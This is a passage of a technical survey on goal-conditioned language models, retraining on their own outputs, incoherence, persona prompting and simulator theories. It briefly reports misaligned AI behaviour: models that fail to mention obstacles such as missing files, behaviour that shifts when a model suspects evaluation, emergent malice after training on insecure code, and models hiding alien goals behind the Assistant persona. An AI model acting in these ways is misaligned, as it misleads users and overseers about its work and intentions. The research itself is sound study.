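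p(diamond | R) = (1/3 · 1) / (1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2) = 1/2

The odds of a first diamond double with each further round.

| Rounds of goal conditioning | First card is a diamond | Success rate | Incoherence (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 67% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 75% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 83% | 0 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 90% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 8/9 | 94% | 0.13 |

Random players start with a diamond half the time, so the first round of retraining makes the opening worse and the second only brings it back to that level. The success rate rises anyway because the agent plays its later cards better. In the ten-round version of the game, the agent starts with a diamond once in 257 games after the first round of retraining and needs nine rounds of retraining to get back to one half.

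The last column uses the 2026 definition of incoherence, which compares the agent's choices with its own success rates. Incoherence falls to zero and then rises, even though the agent keeps improving. After k rounds, the odds of a diamond are 2ᵏ⁻² to 1. From the third round on, a coherent agent would choose at exactly these odds if δ were 1/(k − 2) (infinite when k = 2), so δ has to shrink as the agent improves. Karwowski and Douglas saw the same pattern in small random problems. They proved that incoherence vanishes if δ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and their experiments show that a fixed δ isn't enough.

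### Why the process ends in optimal play

The convergence theorem of Douglas and colleagues concerns tasks with a finite number of states, actions and steps. Let π₀ be the prior and πₖ the policy after k rounds, so that

πₖ₊₁(a | s) = p(a | s, R), with actions drawn from πₖ

If π₀ has full support, meaning that it gives every action some probability in every state, then there is an optimal policy π* such that

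D(π* ‖ πₖ) → 0 as k → ∞

The proof works backwards from the last decision. Suppose first that there is only one decision, and that action a succeeds with probability q(a). Each round multiplies the action's weight by q(a), so

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · q(a)ᵏ

If one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's grows by a factor of 1.125 per round, or about 111 over 40 rounds. Eventually only the best actions have any noticeable probability.

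In a longer task, this argument applies first to the last decision, because nothing comes after it. Once that decision is nearly optimal, each action just before it has a success rate close to the best it can have, so the same argument applies to the preceding decision. Early rounds of retraining may favour the wrong action, as in the card game, but they can only change the odds by a finite factor, which later rounds overcome.

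The published proof also includes the claim that equally good actions keep their original proportions, which is true for a single decision but not in general. If a first heart always won, both openings would be optimal, yet the first round of retraining would reduce the chance of a diamond to 1/5 and later rounds would not change it. The theorem still holds because either opening is optimal, but the final policy can still give more probability to openings that were safe for poor players.

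Full support is essential because if no recorded player ever completes the row of diamonds, the first round removes the diamond opening for good, and the agent wins half its games however long it trains. A language model normally meets this condition formally, since it gives every token at least a tiny probability, but real retraining uses a limited number of games. Suppose random players completed the row once in a million games. With exact retraining, the agent would play it about two thirds of the time after 20 rounds. But after the first round, the agent would play it only about four times in a million games, so a sample of 10,000 games would have a 4% chance of including it, and a model that matched a sample without it would never play it again.

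One exact round of retraining on the model's own outputs is enough to remove self-delusion. When the model in the box game plays for itself, its choice has no connection with where the prize is, so half of its games end with a frog. A predictor trained on those games correctly gives a prize a probability of 1/2. This requires only that someone hides the prize afresh for each game.

The 2024 paper describes retraining only on successful runs, whereas Karwowski and Douglas include the failures too. Both approaches lead to the same choice of actions, because conditioning on success excludes the failures anyway. But a model retrained only on its successes would keep predicting a prize every time. The padlock experiment avoided this by labelling failed games as failures, although the model's play hardly improved.

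### Two other ways to get the same policy

Karwowski and Douglas proved that retraining is equivalent to two procedures that keep the original prior and change the reward instead. Their rewards are logarithms of success probabilities, so a reward of zero means certain success and all other rewards are negative.

One procedure folds the posterior into the reward. (The posterior is the policy that results from conditioning on success.) With a uniform prior, it sets

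rₖ(s, a) = r(s, a) + log πₖ(a | s)

and conditions the prior on success under this new reward, which gives πₖ₊₁. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so each action's chance of success now includes how often the last policy took it. In the card game, the second round gives these weights:

- Diamond first: 1/3 · 1/4 = 1/12
- Heart first: 2/3 · 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/12

The 1/3 and 2/3 are the first round's probabilities for the opening card. After a diamond, a random player completes the row a quarter of the time. After a heart, the agent plays each of the two remaining cards half the time, which contributes another 1/4, and the game then gives a reward half the time. The weights are equal, so the chance of a diamond is 1/2, as before. The original reward came only at the end of the game, but the new one differs between good and bad moves during the game.

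A variant adds each logarithm to the previous step's modified reward. Each addition doubles the effect, so three additions have the same effect as eight rounds of retraining.

The other procedure lowers the temperature, here by raising the success probability of each complete game to the power k. Three diamonds always win, so their probability stays at 1, while that of a game starting with a heart becomes (1/2)ᵏ. A quarter of the random players who start with a diamond complete the row, so the odds of a diamond are

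(1/4) / (1/2)ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁻²

which matches the table. The link between power sampling and repeated goal conditioning relies on the same equivalence.

Folding the posterior into the reward works in any environment, but lowering the temperature is equivalent only if the environment is deterministic. The card game counts as deterministic because its coin toss affects only the final reward. Now suppose the toss instead sends a player who started with a heart into one of two rooms, one where they always win and one where they always lose. Retraining gives the same results as before. But the rooms' success probabilities are 1 and 0, which don't change when raised to a power, so at any temperature a first heart still succeeds half the time and the agent keeps starting with a diamond one time in three.

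Lowering the temperature sharpens the value of each outcome, including outcomes that depended on luck, whereas retraining sharpens each action's average value over good and bad luck. The difference can be tiny. In an example by Karwowski and Douglas, an action has probability 25/61 after two rounds of retraining and 7/17 after lowering the temperature, both about 41%.

### Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

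The deterministic case shows how training can replace extra work at the time of use. A program could reproduce four rounds of retraining in the original card game by rejection sampling, which here means generating games with random players and accepting each one with a probability equal to its chance of success raised to the fourth power. It would accept every row of diamonds and one in 16 of the games that start with a heart. It would need about 6.4 random games for each one it accepted, while the retrained agent plays equally well at the first attempt.

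Best-of-n sampling is a practical method related to this one, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Karwowski and Douglas cite earlier experiments in which RLHF and best-of-n sampling produced similar behaviour, and they see their theorem as an explanation.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the prior, the best policy for a single decision is

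π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp( r(a) / β ) = p(a) · q(a)^(1/β)

With β = 1/4, this is the policy after four rounds of goal conditioning. A weaker penalty corresponds to more rounds. Exact retraining never lowers the success rate, which agrees with Russo's guarantee.

In practice, developers train with limited samples, approximate updates and sometimes a reward that only estimates what people want. Karwowski and Douglas describe the exact relation between this kind of conditioning and methods such as RLHF and GRPO as an open problem. When a text is either right or wrong, one round of exact conditioning removes every failure. Further rounds help language models on such tasks because real models condition imperfectly, so the extra rounds correct prediction error rather than incoherence.

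### What happened in tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on their tic-tac-toe model. They conditioned it on winning, recorded 10,000 games against a random opponent, fine-tuned the model on those games, and repeated the process. The table shows averages over four runs. The last column is the divergence between the conditioned and unconditioned models when the model moves first, their 2024 measure of incoherence.

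| Rounds of fine-tuning | Conditioned, going first | Conditioned, going second | Unconditioned, going first | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 0.5725 | 4.48 |
| 1 | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 0.7250 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 0.7675 | 4.63 |

The conditioned model clearly improved, mostly in the first round. The second round's gain of 0.01 could be due to chance. The model also got better at going second, although it went first in every game it was fine-tuned on.

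The scores without conditioning partly test the theory. A model fine-tuned on the conditioned model's games should play about as well as that model did, even without being conditioned on winning. After one round of retraining it did, scoring 0.7250 against the conditioned model's 0.7125. After two rounds it should have scored about 0.82 but reached only 0.77, so the retraining was far from exact.

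The divergence did not fall steadily. As the researchers say, this doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit. In the card game, too, the first card's contribution to the divergence rises slightly before it falls. But without a steady fall, we can't attribute the gain to reduced incoherence. The extra games may have corrected errors in the model's predictions, or taught it more about positions that arise when one side plays well. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to calculate how often the model would win after each possible move. Comparing those rates with its actual choices would show how much of its shortfall came from misjudging its own later play.

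Karwowski and Douglas used exact calculations for their 140 random problems, applying goal conditioning four times in each. The correlation between higher returns and lower incoherence averaged 0.978 within individual problems and was 0.863 when they pooled all the problems. Any two quantities that change steadily over a few rounds will be strongly correlated, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. In the card game, the relationship reverses after the third round.

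### Which kinds of prompting should matter less

A prompt can select a competent author, supply information, or specify the task. Retraining should make only some of these less useful.

The card game with some experts shows what should happen to prompts that select a competent author. Suppose one prompt implies that 1% of players are experts, another implies 50%, and retraining covers both.

| Rounds | Success with 1% experts | Success with 50% experts | Benefit of the better prompt |
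|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 91% | 23 points |
| 2 | 76% | 95% | 19 points |
| 4 | 91% | 99% | 8 points |
| 8 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.6 points |

Retraining can't replace information supplied in the prompt. In the box game, the model can't find the prize more than half the time however much it is retrained, but with a reliable tip it can find it every time. Similarly, retraining can teach a model sensible defaults for ambiguous requests, or when to ask, but it can't reveal what a particular user wants. The theory therefore predicts that expert personas should lose much of their value after retraining, while facts and clear instructions should keep theirs.

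### Expert personas after post-training

Recent tests of expert personas roughly fit this prediction. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 open-ended questions, using 38 expert roles. Overall quality differed little. The personas mainly changed the style of the answers and worked best on questions that asked for advice, such as on medicine or psychology. Language models judged the answers, and they may rate professional vocabulary higher even when the advice is no better.

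*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every expert persona tested lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Long personas helped in five of eight categories of open-ended request, and a "safety monitor" persona made a model refuse more attempts to misuse it. Personas therefore still change what these models do, but they don't reliably make them more accurate. Frontier models' near-perfect scores on the law school admission test don't show whether personas can improve accuracy, because such high scores leave little room for improvement.

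None of these comparisons shows that training on a model's own outputs caused the change. Showing that requires starting from one model and varying only the training, as Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) did in *PerMix-RLVR*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. All versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on the same set of school maths problems. They then tested the versions with 16 personas, ranging from scientific experts to a kindergartener. The stability score is the accuracy with the worst persona divided by the accuracy with the best, so a score of 1 would mean that the persona made no difference to accuracy.

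| Training | Worst persona, MATH500 | Best persona, MATH500 | Average, MATH500 | Stability, MATH500 | Stability, easy programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 | 0.741 |
| Imitating written solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.805 | 0.750 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 | 0.721 |
| RLVR with varied personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 | 0.767 |

(The stability scores differ slightly from the ratios of the accuracies shown, probably because of averaging over five runs.)

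Ordinary RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, but it made the model only slightly less sensitive to personas on competition maths and slightly more sensitive on easy programming problems. Training the model to imitate written solutions it had not produced itself made it much more stable across personas, but also less accurate. A model can therefore become stable just by learning to ignore the persona, so stability alone is poor evidence that retraining has closed the gap between predictor and policy.

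The fourth version, PerMix-RLVR, was trained with a randomly chosen persona in each prompt, and none of the training personas appeared in the tests. With the worst persona, it was 7 points more accurate on MATH500 than the ordinary RLVR version, with no loss of average accuracy. This fits the condition in the card-game calculation that retraining must cover both prompts. An unfamiliar persona can bring out ways of answering that ordinary RLVR didn't correct because they never came up in training.

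Oh and colleagues also derive a formula for ideal training of this kind. If a model answers correctly with probability μ under some persona, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty:

new accuracy = e^(1/β) · μ / ( e^(1/β) · μ + 1 − μ )

Since the odds rise by the same factor for every persona, the ratio of the worst persona's accuracy to the best's moves towards 1. A factor of about 1.2 accounts for the rise in average accuracy on MATH500. The same factor predicts roughly 32% for the worst persona and 51% for the best, close to the results of ordinary RLVR. But the model trained with personas reached 41% with the worst one. The calculation is rough, because the formula applies to single problems and not to averages. Still, it suggests that this model also learned to keep solving problems properly when a persona implied that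 it couldn't.

All four versions started from a model that had already gone through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how much the first round of post-training reduces sensitivity. Oh and colleagues compared released models and found the Qwen3 family more stable than Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which they link to Qwen3's use of RLVR. But the smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones instead of going through RLVR, and the families differ in many other ways.

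Being less sensitive to personas can be a disadvantage. When the researchers told two models to answer maths problems as a kindergartener, a judge found the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers more childlike than those of the much larger, RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of comparisons, and less childlike in 33%. In the controlled experiment, ordinary RLVR slightly lowered a score for staying in character, from 3.19 to 3.06, while training with varied personas raised it to 3.41. Post-training can thus teach a model to play a part without the part affecting its competence.

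### Sensitivity to wording

The evidence on wording in general is less favourable to the prediction. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) measured how much of the variation in Llama 2's answers came from paraphrasing the question. This share was consistently larger after RLHF than before, which the paper takes as a sign that post-training may have made the model overfit to particular phrasings.

However, the measure may exaggerate the change. Suppose paraphrasing contributes 1 unit of variance and random sampling contributes 3, so that paraphrasing accounts for 25% of the total. If post-training cuts the sampling variance to 1, paraphrasing's share rises to 50% even though wording has no more effect than before. Llama 2 is also an old model, from 2023.

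Newer models may seem less sensitive to prompts because they are larger, rather than because of their post-training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that, within a family of models, sensitivity on a set of science questions fell steadily as the number of parameters grew. In Sadrieh's review, however, the Llama 2 chat models became slightly more variable with size. Newer models usually differ from older ones in both size and post-training, so comparing them can't separate the two causes.

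Even the measured effect of post-training can depend on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well base and post-trained models judge who wrote a text. On a standard scale of discrimination, the average absolute change in this ability after post-training was 0.43. But putting the question first shifted the measured change in a given case by 0.30 on average. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts tested. A study that uses a single prompt could easily reach the wrong conclusion about what post-training did.

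### What current models still need from their context

Clear instructions still help. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and found that those with specialist terms and explicit directions gave steadier results. A program that rewrote prompts this way reduced variation in performance on coding tasks by up to 40.7%. Specialist terms might also make an expert author more likely, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of specifying the task. But the paper attributes the effect to less ambiguity in the prompt, and explicit directions are weak evidence of the writer's skill.

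*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that, in two tests, these models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. The models needed information about what the user wanted to hear, rather than a more competent author to imitate, since reporting a missing file takes no special skill. Retraining would teach this only if the reward depended on reporting obstacles, and a reward for finished work might even discourage such reports.

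Developers are also building better ways to give models information. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes during long tasks and search earlier parts of its work that no longer fit in its context.

The setup around a model can also greatly affect its performance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, when it used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The difference of almost 30 points shows that a heavily post-trained model can have an ability that it uses fully in one context but not in another. It doesn't measure sensitivity to phrasing, because a setup can also control what the model remembers and how it receives information.

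## How the formal accounts relate to role play, simulators and personas

When Douglas and colleagues described incoherence in 2024, people already had an informal explanation of why prompts matter. In this explanation, a language model plays whatever character its prompt suggests, so a prompt that suggests the wrong character gets poor results. Some of the informal claims are the mixture formulas in different words, and others go beyond what the formulas cover.

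### Role play and the game of 20 questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the text that a developer puts before a conversation. This text describes an assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is what someone who fits that description would say, so the model plays that part. The conversation then adds to the description or overrides it, and users can lead the model into a different part without meaning to.

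A model does not settle on a character in advance, as an actor who has studied one role does. Shanahan and colleagues use the terms of Janus, a pseudonymous writer who in 2022 called such a model a simulator and its characters simulacra. They describe the characters that fit the text so far as being in "superposition", which they define as a distribution over all possible simulacra. This distribution is the mixture of authors, with weights that change as the text grows. "Staying in character" is Bayesian updating on that text, including the parts the model wrote.

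"Role play with large language models" uses the example of 20 questions, a game in which the model thinks of an object and the user guesses it. Instead of choosing an object at the start, the model gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and names an object that fits them at the end. Suppose the possible objects are a cat, a dog, a car and a bicycle, all equally likely. When the user asks whether the object is alive, the model says yes half the time and no half the time, then names one of the two objects that fit, with equal probability. It names each object a quarter of the time, just like a person who chose one at random at the start, so complete games can't reveal the difference. But if the user regenerates the final answer, the model will name the other object that fits half the time.

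In 20 questions, the model treats its own earlier output as evidence about the hidden object, just as it does about the prize's location in the box game. This does no harm in 20 questions, because no object exists apart from the answers, which only need to be consistent. In the box game, there is a real prize in one of the boxes, so a consistent answer can still be wrong. Staying in character becomes self-delusion when the character would have known a fact that the model has no access to.

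Shanahan and colleagues also suggest regenerating an answer to find out why it is false. The answer will change each time if the model is making it up, but will stay the same if the model's information is out of date, as when it says that France are the football world champions. Self-delusion limits this test, because once a guess such as "Maxwell" is in the context, later statements will tend to be consistent with it. The test therefore works only if the user regenerates the text from before the guess.

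Their claim that the underlying model has no beliefs or goals of its own, and that it is "role-play all the way down", has no formal counterpart. The formulas give probabilities of words and actions, regardless of who or what one thinks has goals.

### Why exaggerated praise might backfire

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argues that flattering the character in a prompt helps only up to a point. Describing the character as smart and honest should make its answers more accurate, because characters described that way are more often right. But a character with an IQ of 9,000 is probably in a work of fiction, where supposed geniuses often make foolish mistakes.

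The formal counterpart is conditioning on a description that unreliable sources use more often than reliable ones. Suppose three quarters of texts have a factual narrator, and characters in them answer correctly 95% of the time. The rest are fiction, where characters answer correctly 60% of the time. Factual narrators are twice as likely as fiction to call a character smart and honest, but fiction is 100 times as likely to give a character an IQ of 9,000.

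| Description in the prompt | Probability of a factual narrator | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 86% |
| Smart and honest | 86% | 90% |
| IQ of 9,000 | 3% | 61% |

Adding that the story is completely true would not help if fiction contains such assurances as often as factual writing does. In the earlier explanation about very high thresholds, extreme scores tended to reflect luck, whereas in Nardo's explanation extreme praise marks the text as fiction. Nardo supports this claim with an argument about fiction, not a measurement.

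### Sudden changes of character

Nardo's main claim, called the Waluigi effect after Luigi's rival in Nintendo's games, is that giving a model a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Nardo also conjectured that long conversations tend to collapse into the bad character. A bad character can pretend to be good, so good behaviour doesn't rule it out, but a single bad act rules out the good character, just as a single heart ruled out an expert in the card game.

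A reader answered with a calculation. Suppose the good character always outputs A, the bad one outputs A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of one half. Every A doubles the odds that the character is good. After ten As, the probability that it is bad is 1 in 1,025. Half of all conversations eventually contain a B. With exact updating, the chance of ending up with the bad character equals its starting weight.

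Other readers replied that a model's memory is limited. If it holds only the last ten outputs, the bad character's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025. If the bad character also keeps repeating B after the first one, every conversation eventually collapses, but half of those that survive the first ten outputs would still be intact about 1,400 outputs later. Each extra output in memory doubles that time, and with a memory of 100 outputs, the time exceeds 10³⁰ outputs. Nardo accepted that the first reader was probably right about the mathematics, and later wrote that the collapse is not inevitable.

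Nardo argues that the opposite character is so easy to reach because describing a set of traits takes a lot of information, while reversing them takes very little. This explanation has no formal counterpart yet, though Nardo was still trying to connect it to formal measures of complexity.

The discussion also raised a more basic problem, that a model's distribution can be divided into characters in many ways. We can describe the random players in the three-card game as one kind of player who tosses a coin before each card, or as eight equally common kinds, each with a different fixed sequence of three cards. One of the eight is an expert who always plays three diamonds. Both descriptions give every game the same probability, so no amount of data could favour either. Whether a first diamond is evidence about who is playing therefore depends on which description we use. Incoherence doesn't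 have this problem, because both of its definitions use only the probabilities of actions and of success.

### Post-training as the choice of a persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to post-trained models. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response. This would explain why training a model to insert security flaws into code can make it express a wish to harm people, and why the effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code.

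In the strictest form of the proposal, each training example updates the weights of the mixture just as a prompt does, according to how likely each character was to give that response. Suppose a well-meaning character adds a flaw that nobody asked for 1% of the time and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. Three examples with unrequested flaws multiply the odds of the malicious character over the well-meaning one by 125,000. If the prompt asks for the flaw and both characters comply equally often, the odds stay the same.

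Marks and colleagues think this strict form is too strong, partly because of a coin-flip experiment. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. In one case, the model continued with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other side 1%. The preference appeared across 50 variants, whereas the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

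Evidence about the speaker should not change the odds of a fair coin, but conditioning on a good outcome does, much as asking for a high score favours gambles that happened to pay off. Marks and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that post-training may have taught the model to predict that events will go as the Assistant would like. Another explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. They don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right.

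The formal accounts also do not address whether the Assistant explains all of the system's goal-directed behaviour. The possibilities range from a model that is like a neutral operating system on which the Assistant runs to one that has alien goals of its own and only pretends to be the Assistant.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training changes how the model selects its characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to have Alice lie, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, so that no character lies. In the second case, a question could bring out a less knowledgeable character even if its wording gave no evidence of ignorance.

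### What the prompt engineering claim amounts to

Douglas and colleagues propose that incoherence explains the need for careful prompting in a single sentence of their discussion of limitations and future work. They present the idea as a supplement to the intuitive explanations from Shanahan and colleagues. Neither the padlock nor the tic-tac-toe experiment varied the wording of a prompt, and Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as a next step. Shanahan and colleagues mainly address apparent deception and self-awareness, not why one wording produces more accurate answers than another.

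In the card game, better prompts help even a model that only role-plays, so their benefits are weak evidence for the proposal. When a prompt raised the share of experts from 1% to 50%, the goal-conditioned agent's success rate rose from 68% to 91%. A model that imitates the players without conditioning on success would go from 38% to 69%. This second model gains more from the prompt, even though it doesn't choose its first card by how likely it is to win and so can't misjudge its later moves when choosing.

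Douglas and colleagues make a more specific prediction. If nothing in the context can select competent agents, even a large model should perform at a more average level, and this limit should fade with further training on its own outputs. The role-play account would also predict the more average performance, but the effect of further training depends on feedback from the model's own actions, which that account doesn't discuss.

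### When good prediction gives poor simulation

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023) criticises Janus's terms. Its first objection is that "simulation" suggests a single imitation of reality. If a prompt begins with a news report that John McCain was seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub, a model may infer with fair confidence that it comes from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, but not who wrote it or when. Its prediction is therefore a distribution over all the possibilities. In the comments, a defender of the frame said they had always understood a simulation as such a distribution. The critic agreed that Janus meant this, so the disagreement is mostly about the word.

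The second problem is more serious. Janus had suggested that training pushes a model to generate texts indistinguishable from its training data. The critic describes a model that, at each token, gives a 1% probability to a marker that never occurs in that data, and that repeats the marker forever once it has appeared. This raises the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 units per token, yet 99.996% of its 1,000-token texts will contain the marker.

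A model can predict its training text almost as well as possible and still generate text unlike it. Suppose every training text begins with a code calculated from the passage that follows, and that checking the code is easy but producing a matching code and passage one token at a time is very hard. A model could use a mismatch to detect that it was reading its own output. What it wrote after that would not affect its prediction error, because mismatched texts never appear in training.

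Unlike the gap that Douglas and colleagues describe, this one affects only imperfect models, because a perfect predictor's texts follow the same distribution as its training data. In practice, either gap might cause a model to go wrong in a long task, and a better prompt would not necessarily fix both.

Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, also expects long generated texts to drift away from the training data. In one example, a prompt gives the title of a blog post without its text and asks what the post says about the history of the field, and the model summarises the post anyway. Barnes suggests that this happens partly because some training documents have lost text or images that their writers could see. If so, it is a case of the hidden information in the box game, because the writers knew the missing content and the model continues as if it had the same information.

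Defenders of the simulator frame reply that it keeps people from confusing a model with its characters. Someone who thinks of the model only as a predictor might wonder whether it is an agent that wants to reduce its prediction error. The frame also leads people to expect different behaviour when the context implies different authors. The critic accepted that the frame had probably improved people's thinking on average.

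### Models that predict themselves

A second objection is that a post-trained model may be predicting its own words rather than a human author's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how widely models spread their probability over possible next tokens. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters was much more certain when reading its own text than other models' text, while the base model showed almost no difference. Each of five different models was also most certain about its own text, which suggests that the Llama result was not simply due to its text being easier to predict.

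If a model can tell its own text from other people's, it could in principle avoid both of the failures that Douglas and colleagues describe. It could expect to complete a row of diamonds that it had started, and it could learn that its own choice of box gives no information about the prize. But recognising its own text is not enough, since Gemma 3 stuck more firmly to an answer that appeared as its own.

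*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* develops the idea into a theory of agency. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true once the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is an outcome that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. The theory still lacks a full mathematical model, according to the essay.

Accurate self-prediction also doesn't ensure that an agent acts well. The runner who always took the forest trail, and would have turned towards the chasm on the ridge, could predict both choices correctly and still succeed only 75% of the time. Something else has to favour self-fulfilling predictions that lead to good outcomes over those that lead to bad ones.

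The essay's main evidence is a set of tests in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial. When it thought it was being evaluated, it still behaved unethically about 25% of the time. It did so more readily when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or simulation than when it suspected a trap. This fits the theory, but a model continuing a familiar kind of story would probably behave the same way.

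*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tests more directly whether the model acts as if it were predicting what "Qwen3" would do. The researchers trained the model on documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. If the model were only predicting Qwen3, it should act on the belief anyway. It did so to a moderate extent when the belief was harmless, but much less when acting on it would harm the user. When the researchers put the same information in the prompt instead, the model did not act on the belief at all. A Bayesian predictor would use the information whether it came from training or the prompt, so these results are hard to reconcile with any account in which the model simply predicts a character.

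### If one persona dominates

The third objection is that post-training may give one persona nearly all the weight, leaving little for a prompt to select. Shanahan and colleagues raised this possibility in their 2023 discussion of base models, where they said that fine-tuning might start to break down the distinction between simulator and simulacra.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that post-training moves models towards one region of the space of personas but "only loosely tethers them to it". Models often drifted away from that region when users asked them to reflect on their own processes or were emotionally vulnerable. Keeping the models' internal activations within a fixed range made their behaviour more stable.

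Marks and colleagues add that post-trained models still behave much like base models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem. So even if the Assistant dominates within conversations, the format of a prompt can matter because it determines whether the Assistant appears at all.

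### How to tell the accounts apart

Each account makes at least one prediction that the others don't. The persona selection model predicts that training on a narrow behaviour will change unrelated behaviour, and that rewording the training prompts can prevent this. Superposition predicts that regenerating an answer can reveal a different character who fits the same text. If a model predicts itself, it should respond differently to the same words depending on whether it wrote them.

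Only the incoherence account predicts that a model will avoid a plan because people usually fail to finish it, even if the model would finish it every time. Researchers could test this by putting records of the three-card game in a prompt. In one version, players who start with a diamond complete the row a quarter of the time. In the other, they always complete it. Players in both versions start with each card equally often. The table shows how often a model should start with a diamond, assuming that it would always complete the row itself.

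| How the model chooses | Others complete the row 1/4 of the time | Others always complete the row |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the recorded players | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Goal conditioning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal conditioning that foresees its own later moves (δ = 1) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A model with a fixed persona might ignore the records and play the same way in both versions, like a model that foresees its own moves. Changing the reward for a first heart would help separate the two, because only a model that compares the openings' chances of success should then change its choice.
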